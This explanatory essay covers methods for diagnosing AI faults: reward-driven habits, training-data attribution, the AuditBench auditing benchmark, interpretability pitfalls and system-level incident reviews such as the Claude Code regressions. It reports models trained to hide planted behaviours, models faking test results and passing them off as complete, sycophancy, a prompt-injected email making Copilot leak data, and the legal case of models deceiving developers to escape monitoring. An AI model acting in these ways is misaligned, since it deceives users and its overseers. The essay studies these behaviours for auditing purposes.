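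This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet other users were seeing goblins too. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses given with the instructions to those given without them. This comparison came closer to a causal test because OpenAI controlled whether the model had the instructions. But it did not vary the reward, so some other part of the training could have raised both rates.

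The habit could also have reinforced itself, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This intervention changed the product but not the model's training. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, whatever the original cause.

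GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but goblins became more common again. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The recurrence shows that the Nerdy instructions were not necessary for the habit, and it fits the idea that goblins had got into the training data. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of that data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026).

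A full causal test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the suspect reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins. OpenAI reports no such test. Its explanation is still convincing, because rewarding a kind of answer is known to make it more common and the habit was strongest where the reward applied. The evidence does not show how much of the habit came directly from the reward and how much came from the reused answers. Later models will not show this either, because OpenAI corrected both at once.

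### Checking an attribution by retraining

Researchers use training-data attribution to try to identify the training examples that gave a model a particular behaviour. They can check the result by removing those examples and training the model again, which should make the behaviour rarer if the attribution is correct. For comparison, they also need to train the model with the same number of examples removed at random, since any large cut in the data could change the model.

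Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applied this check to a fault that arose by accident. It studied OLMo 2 7B, a small model whose makers published its training data and copies of the model saved at several stages of training. Before one stage, the model refused requests to, for example, spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. That stage used about 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

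Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity for a harmful answer and for a refusal, and took the difference. They then calculated the same kind of difference for every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the first one. In the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a crude or harmful request and the other refused.

| Change to the data before retraining | Fall in harmful answers |
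|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap which answer is marked as better | 78% |
| Remove all answers written by the four worst of the 20 models that produced the data | 84% |

The swap is particularly good evidence, because it kept the same text in the training data and reversed only what that text taught the model. It slightly reduced the model's mathematical ability. The last change is harder to interpret, since the four models' answers may have differed from the rest in many ways. More than a third of the harmful answers remained after the first change, so the 30,000 pairs were an important cause but probably not the only one.

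Retraining a large model for every suspected cause is usually too expensive, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models by chance. Researchers therefore also test attribution methods on facts whose source they already know. *DATE-LM* (2025) combines this approach with retraining. It plants false facts in the training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada, then removes the ten examples the attribution method ranks highest for each subject and retrains to see whether the model still repeats the falsehood.

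Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so that it could have learned them only from the documents they supplied. When one document stated each fact, the well-known method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10 percent of its top 50 were correct. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced its success rate to almost zero. A plain keyword search did much better, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

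One problem was that standard methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it state the fact. They also give little weight to words that the model has learned well. If the model predicts a word with probability *p*, the usual calculation multiplies that word's influence by 1 − *p*. A word predicted with 99 percent confidence therefore keeps a hundredth of its influence, while a surprising but irrelevant word keeps nearly all of it. Yu, Wang and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential words. As a result, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

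They then checked the first of these changes by retraining on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents TRAK originally ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 8 percent. With the corrected ranking, the drop was 40 percent. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that no particular documents were responsible, when the method had failed to find them.

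### AuditBench

Investigators of real models rarely learn whether their conclusions were right. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the behaviours to be found. They made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to admit to the behaviour. Some models flatter every user, and some secretly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others write the expected test results into the code when a programming problem is impossible and present this as a complete solution, much as the invoicing agent did with its date.

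An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times and counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. This is a generous standard, since someone auditing a real model would not know which guess to believe.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
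|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model's answer must follow, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without the helper, a second model that wrote many varied prompts, the three best methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them too little. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never tried it.

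Honesty steering alters a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. Here it hindered the investigator, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Other tools that read or alter the internals helped on some models and hurt on others. Five such tools raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

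These results challenge the expectation that the answer lies inside the model, because the most successful tools examined only what the models wrote. One internal tool helped the investigator discover a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one without the tool, but two of the methods with a helper found it in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the investigator. In one case, an internal tool showed features associated with competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was faking test results, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better tools also make a large difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on half of the benchmark, an improved form of honesty steering found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91 percent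 of cases, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original tool. The improved form is roughly level with the best method in the table, which scored 83 to 87 percent on the same kinds of model.

The benchmark also tests only whether an auditor can identify a model's hidden habit, which is possible without knowing anything about how the model carries it out.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

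Training a model on one narrow subject may leave traces in its internal activity that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 such models before and after the narrow training, giving them the first few words of unrelated web pages as input. They then added the average difference back into the trained model to exaggerate the training's effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about the science of cakes.

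An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models after at most five exchanges with each. Without it, the best investigator identified the subject for only 39 percent, even with 50 exchanges. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A tool that works well on planted behaviours may therefore fail on behaviours that arose from large and varied training data.

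Researchers can make planted behaviours more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the traces became too faint for their investigators to use, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Half of the AuditBench models were trained on a similar mixture of example conversations and ordinary ones. They were harder to audit than the other half, which were trained on documents, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

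A stronger reply is to study habits that nobody planted. The fault in OLMo 2 was one such habit, and Kane and colleagues tested another. A large search for unusual prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model on examples of each behaviour, again changing only 5 percent of the adjustable parameters. This training produced 64 percent of the full-training score for false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

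### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internal workings of AI models has a similar problem. The paper demonstrates this with a language model whose parameters are random, so it has learned nothing. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

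One likely reason is that different words produce different activity even in a random network, so the classifier can learn which patterns go with praise. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a network's activity into features that people can label. Features from random networks can score almost as well for interpretability as features from trained ones.

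Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time on the trained network and 70 percent on the random one, only the ten-point difference can reflect what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes others look much smaller. It also recommends stating how uncertain each finding is. Attributions that researchers have confirmed by retraining are less prone to this problem, because removing the data identified by a false attribution should not change the model's behaviour more than removing random data would.

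### Too many explanations

Even a sound analysis may not produce a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, to output "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might produce the output alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543, most of them incompatible with one another.

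A network can carry out this task in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The researchers looked for two candidate procedures in the network and found perfect matches for both. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the inner layers grew from two neurons to five.

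Researchers study a model's internals because several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour, but the internals can also fit several explanations. Networks often contain spare pathways that can each produce the answer alone. Disabling one may then leave the answer unchanged, as in the example of the two assassins.

Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. That is reasonable when the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. But they may make different predictions about what would happen if someone edited the network, and a developer who wants to remove a fault needs to know that. Others want stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to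 single one out in these experiments.

The networks were also far simpler than any language model, and training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Large models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but think anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

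A developer can sometimes repair a fault without deciding which circuit caused it. Xiao and Aranguri reduced OLMo 2's harmful answers by changing its training data, and did not need to know which neurons produced those answers.

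## The view that an incident belongs to the whole system

Suppose the invoicing agent's lucky patch goes live and the shop sends out wrong invoices for a week. Better tests, a more careful approval or a glance at the outgoing post could each have prevented this.

People who hold the fifth view explain an incident by describing how all these parts interacted. Their main tool is the post-incident review, an organised inquiry into how a failure happened and what should change.

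Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that every complex system always contains faults. Safeguards catch most single faults, so a disaster usually happens only when several combine. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker adds that a "root cause" is just where the investigators stopped looking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, points out that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

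Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) mention such a case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI concluded that together they might have caused the flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately could have approved all of them.

### The five whys

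Many companies look for a root cause with the five whys, a technique Toyota made popular. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then why that happened, and continues until the answer seems basic enough to fix.

The shop's owner might start by asking why the invoices were wrong. The program used a fixed date because the agent wrote it in, and the agent did that because the bug report quoted only one invoice. The report quoted only one because the shop's form has room for one example, so the owner would conclude that the form is the root cause. The owner's business partner might start by asking why customers received wrong invoices. Nobody checked them because the clerk who used to do so had moved to packing for the busy December period, which makes staffing the root cause. Both explanations are true, but each omits the causes found in the other.

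Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) draws on Dekker and Leveson to criticise the five whys, and its title suggests asking "how" instead. "Why did you approve that patch?" invites the owner to defend the decision, whereas "How did you decide to approve it?" invites a description of what the owner could see at the time. The five whys still take little time and effort, and either of the shop's chains would lead to a useful repair, but the investigator may make one repair and consider the matter closed. Teaching slides on Leveson's methods, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn that organisations which do this tend to fix symptoms and have the same accident again.

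### CAST, step by step

Leveson's alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The slides illustrate it with Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people. Paul Nelson, a pilot at the airline, analyzed the crash. MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) lists the method's nine steps and applies them to the theft of card data from the retailer TJX.

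1. Define the system and the hazard. For flight 5191, the hazard was an aircraft using the wrong runway.
2. State the safety requirement that the system failed to meet, which here was to keep aircraft off the wrong runways.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back.
4. List the events just before the accident. The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22 and took off in the dark.
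5. Examine the equipment. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but runway 26 was too short for it.
6. Move up the diagram level by level, and explain why each person or organisation acted as they did.
7. Look for gaps in coordination and communication.
8. Look for changes over time that weakened the controls.
9. Recommend improvements.

Most of the work is in the sixth step, where the investigator records what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, what they wrongly believed and what circumstances they were in.

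| | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Did not check the runway's heading against the compass | They were on runway 22 | Darkness, lack of sleep and an inaccurate airport chart |
| Controller | Cleared the aircraft for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway | It had reached runway 22 | Lack of sleep, and sole charge of both tower and radar |
| Airline | Left a local notice out of the crew's flight papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would include such notices | Bankruptcy |
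| Airport | Changed a taxiway and put up only the minimum signs | Following federal guidelines was enough | Full compliance at its last three inspections |

The investigator assumes that people acted reasonably given what they knew, partly to guard against hindsight. For instance, the crew expected to see no runway lights because they believed that lights were out all over the airport, even though the unlit runway looks like an obvious warning now.

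The seventh step explains how a warning could fail to reach the crew although several organisations were involved in passing it on. The airport faxed its local notice to the airline. The airline relied on the broadcast to tell the crew, and the controller had not put all the local notices on the broadcast. The eighth step would add a last-minute change to the airport's construction plan and the airline's efforts to cut costs.

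A five-whys inquiry that began with the aircraft's position would probably have ended with the compass check and a recommendation to retrain pilots. Retraining would do little to help the next tired crew with a wrong chart and one controller doing two jobs. However, CAST also has a weakness. Nobody can rerun the flight with a second controller or a correct chart, so the investigator ends up with a list of plausible contributions and no measure of how much each one mattered.

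Software is easier to rerun. *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes how researchers there have begun to apply the method to AI incidents. Anthropic's 2026 investigation of its own coding agent was not a CAST analysis, but it shows how a review of a whole system can work when the investigators can also run experiments.

### Three changes to Claude Code

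In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
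| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of all three current models |

The first change was deliberate. At the "high" setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic found in tests that "medium" gave slightly worse results much faster, so it made medium the default and announced this in a message inside the program. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. Anthropic knew about the loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

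The bug came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but discards the copy after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after an hour, the whole conversation had to be processed again, so the engineers decided to shorten it once by removing old reasoning. By mistake, the program kept removing reasoning at every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Each deletion also made the processed copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

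This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, which short tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, run only inside the company, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

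The reruns did not reproduce the users' complaints because they did not recreate the conditions of the original sessions. An engineer who cannot reproduce a complaint will naturally suspect that the user is mistaken. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests a better reviewer with more context might have prevented the problem, although Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate.

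### The 3 percent loss

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a wider set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

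A loss of this size is easy to miss. If an instruction lowered an agent's task completion rate from 80 percent to 77 percent, a tester would need about 1,500 tasks with the instruction and another 1,500 without it before the difference exceeded the margin of error. With 500 of each, the margin would be about five points. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks it used. When engineers remove many lines and run many tests, one drop of 3 percent could also be chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely. The ablation does not show how much of the users' frustration that week came from this line, and Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

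### Why it looked like a general decline

Different people ran into these faults at different times. Someone who kept the default setting would have noticed a decline in early March. Someone who always chose high effort might have had no trouble until late March, when they returned from a break and found the agent forgetful. By April 11 Anthropic had dealt with both problems, and five days later it introduced the third. Users who compared their experiences would have found contradictions that no single cause could explain, and some had noticed nothing.

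Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It credits users who sent reports and reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible. People often report incidents with this kind of product. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

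Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the harness was at fault, not the models. If so, examining the models' internals would not have revealed the bug, and retraining the models would have wasted money. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models was the opposite case, because it came from training.

The sequence also supports the warning against stopping at one root cause. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on April 10 and released the harmful instruction on April 16. The two were unrelated, but both got through because Anthropic's checks differed too much from how its customers used the product. Its planned improvements mostly address that shared weakness. More of its staff will use the public version, and Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change and gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

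Anthropic explains that it wanted shorter waits and lower costs. It doesn't say who weighed these against quality or what information about users' experience reached them, and a CAST analyst would still ask about both.

### What users inferred

Before Anthropic published its findings, users had to work out the cause from outside the company. They traded anecdotes, test results and prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Fortune (2026) described speculation about the company's motives and about whether it had enough computing power for its growing number of customers.

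The most detailed attempt came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates her public complaint to April 2. In the complaint, quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that her team had noticed worse performance on complex engineering "starting in February".

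The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the agent between January 30 and April 1. Claude itself wrote the analysis from engineer Ben Vanik's logs, and Vanik published a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions |
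|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These records of what the agent did are good evidence that its behaviour changed. Vanik also estimated that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

The complaint linked the decline to another change Anthropic made between March 5 and March 12, when it stopped showing users the model's reasoning. Vanik's sessions became noticeably worse around March 8. In a Hacker News thread about the complaint, he argued that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to the load on its computers and had hidden the reasoning so nobody would notice.

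Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the same thread that the change affected only the display. The lower default effort setting had arrived on almost the same day, so the timing fitted either explanation. Cherny explained how to restore the display and how to raise the effort setting, so users could have separated the two explanations with a counterfactual test. One user raised the effort setting, turned off a feature called adaptive thinking, and reported the impression after one night that Claude worked as well as before. Vanik wrote that he had already made similar adjustments without success.

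His own data gave little support to the rationing theory. If Anthropic cut reasoning when its computers were busy, blocks of reasoning should have been longer outside working hours. Before March 8 they were about 10 percent longer, but afterwards they were 18 percent shorter. The analysis still treated the larger hourly swings as a sign of rationing, although the most extreme hour contained only 13 blocks. Anthropic says that it never deliberately degrades its models and that the systems that run them were unaffected. Outsiders can't check this, and Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, was still asking in May whether a capacity shortage had played a part.

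Other explanations were possible. In early March Vanik had begun running ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three, on many more projects. One commenter suggested that the agents had by then produced so much code that neither people nor agents could work on it well. Vanik's count of bad phrases, such as "good stopping point", went from zero before March 8 to 173 in the 17 days after. But he had chosen the phrases from incidents in the bad period, so some increase was almost guaranteed, a circularity that also affects experiments on misbehaviour.

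Users were therefore right that quality had fallen and that a loss of reasoning had something to do with it. They were probably wrong that hiding the reasoning was the cause, and they had no good evidence of rationing.

Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete too. In Vanik's logs, the number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, before any of the three changes. Hidden reasoning can't explain this drop, because the reasoning was still visible then. Cherny named a likelier cause. Opus 4.6 had launched with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. When another user sent in five transcripts, Cherny found that they had used high effort throughout, so the default effort level was not the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and its answers were correct on the turns where it reasoned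 deeply. Anthropic's published account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

### Sorting an agent's failures

Vanik could see what the agent did but not what Anthropic had changed. Ezell and colleagues describe the records an investigator needs to connect the two. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. These often form a chain in which a system factor makes a failure more likely, a contextual factor triggers it, and a cognitive error is the last step before the harm.

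| Kind of cause | Examples | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data, training method, system prompt, harness | Change logs, technical documentation, logs from each part of the harness |
| Contextual factor | Unclear request, broken tool, malicious web page | The user's prompts, outside text the agent read, tool versions and error messages |
| Cognitive error | Overlooking, misunderstanding, choosing badly, carrying out a plan badly | Stated reasoning, replies and actions |

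They illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that adds card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and write a duplicate, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or choose the right design but leave out error handling. "Cognitive" here labels observable faults and does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

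Most of the problems Claude Code's users saw, such as the agent forgetting its aims and editing files it hadn't read, belong in the last row of the table. All three causes Anthropic found belong in the first row. A dated public change log would have let users test those explanations weeks earlier.

Without such records, an investigator may be unable to choose between explanations that require different fixes. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues note that Copilot may have mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public reports do not show which happened. The activity logs and the model's stated reasoning might show this, although the stated reasoning could differ from the process that produced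 the model's actions.

The framework is narrower than CAST because it focuses on the agent. It has no obvious place for the fact that Anthropic's staff were using a different version from the one customers used. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as design changes, risk assessments and approvals.

### Records for a replay

Any rerun needs the messages and files, but Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the exact version of the model and the system, and the settings that control randomness. Investigators may also need the harness's code and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the incident. For Claude Code, they would have needed to know how long a session had been idle and which experiments were running that day.

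Developers often delete such records to save storage or protect privacy. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. Vanik wrote that Claude Code also deletes users' local logs after 20 days unless they change a setting, and he had lost most of his logs from January, when he thought the agent was at its best.

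Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when someone reports an incident, and keep logs longer where agents handle money or other sensitive matters. Public reports could leave out private details that investigators would see on request. Keeping these logs would help investigators, but developers would also be storing a lot of personal information about people who are never involved in an incident.

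### What reporting rules ask about causes

Current laws mostly specify which events a company must report and how soon. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main laws. The European Union's AI Act covers any "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Companies must report infrastructure disruptions within two days, deaths within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

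California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines the term the same way.

Both definitions require a judgment about causes before anyone has investigated fully. A European company has to decide whether its system "led to" the harm, perhaps indirectly. In California, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is harmed, as long as the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Telling deception from a mistake is the central problem of model forensics, and the developer has 15 days to do it. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm one software bug in its own product, so early reports will often have to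 give provisional causes.

Rules about how to investigate are less developed. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which called for companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and provide a "root cause analysis". The analysis was to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. When they wrote, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use. A company could presumably have met the request with five whys or a full study of its organisation.

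The Claude Code episode would probably not have met any of these definitions, since it caused lost work and bad code but no known injury or major damage. Anthropic published its account voluntarily.

### If everything is to blame, what should anyone fix?

Critics of the systems approach worry that a long list of contributing factors leaves nobody responsible and nothing specific to fix. The analysis of flight 5191 covers at least ten people and organisations, from the crew to the federal aviation authority. An AI company could use the same approach to spread the blame for its carelessness across its users, suppliers and regulators.

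Leveson replies that blaming the nearest person often fixes nothing. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts her example of American railways in the late nineteenth century. In seven years, about 16,000 workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed workers' errors until the practice was outlawed. The psychologist James Reason (1997) suggests that organisations persist with blame, retraining and new procedures, even when these make little difference, because being seen to do something relieves anxiety.

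The railway case is a counterexample to the claim that a systems analysis leaves nothing to fix, since the remedy was a single, specific change. It also shows that one factor can matter far more than the others, which a list that gives them equal space will hide. AI developers have an advantage because they can often measure each factor's effect with ablations. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic reversed a setting, corrected some code, deleted an instruction, and then changed how it tests.

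CAST also assigns responsibility more precisely than the objection implies, because it lists what each person and organisation was supposed to do. A regulator can therefore see that the airline had a duty to give its crews the local notices and did not. The MIT slides leave blame to the courts because people who fear punishment are less likely to explain what happened. Separating investigation from blame works only if the courts or regulators can obtain the facts, and Ezell and colleagues observe that AI developers have poor incentives to share theirs.

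Limited resources are a more practical difficulty, since a small company can't draw a control structure for every bad patch. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators want operators to decide clearly which incidents and near misses deserve an investigation.

A systems investigation also has to stop somewhere. Nelson's analysis ends with the aviation authority, but he could have gone on to ask who set its budget. Dekker's remark about root causes therefore applies to CAST as well, and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the subjectivity of choosing which events to include. An investigator can sensibly stop when nobody could act on a further answer. The shop's owner can improve the tests, try a second order before approving a patch and ask someone to check the invoices, but can't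 change how the developer trained the agent, only report the fault.

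## Does knowing the outcome distort the review?

A post-incident review usually begins because something went wrong, so the reviewers know the outcome before they judge the decisions behind it. The outcome is useful evidence about the process. In the Bayes example, a single failed fix lowered the owner's confidence in the agent from 0.70 to 0.37. But reviewers may give the outcome too much weight, and so condemn a sound process after an unlucky failure or approve an unsound one after a lucky success.

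A single outcome should not change the judgment of a reviewer who already knows the odds. Psychologists therefore tell people the odds in advance when testing whether they overreact to outcomes.

### One operation, two endings

In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 percent of patients. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead, depending on the version. The students rated the decision higher when the man survived than when he died.

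Each student saw both endings, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending.

| Study and decision maker | Rating after success | Rating after death or failure | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
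| 1988, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 1988, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 2023, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2023, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two average ratings divided by a standard deviation, so in the 2023 physician case the gap was slightly more than one standard deviation. The replication confirms that the effect exists, but its size is harder to compare with the original because the designs differ. Before rating the decision, participants in 2023 also had to say whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome. Neither study included a group that saw no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

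Some people judge a decision by its outcome even though they say the outcome should not count. Most of the 2023 participants said that it should count, and they may simply think a "good decision" is one that turns out well. But the 44 who said that it definitely or probably should not count still gave an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. In 1988, seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes should not count, but they showed the bias too.

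Baron and Hershey's last experiment is harder to explain away, because the classmate who lost made better choices than the one who won. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck, drew a black card, sensibly switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the classmate drew a red card from the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again. After the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

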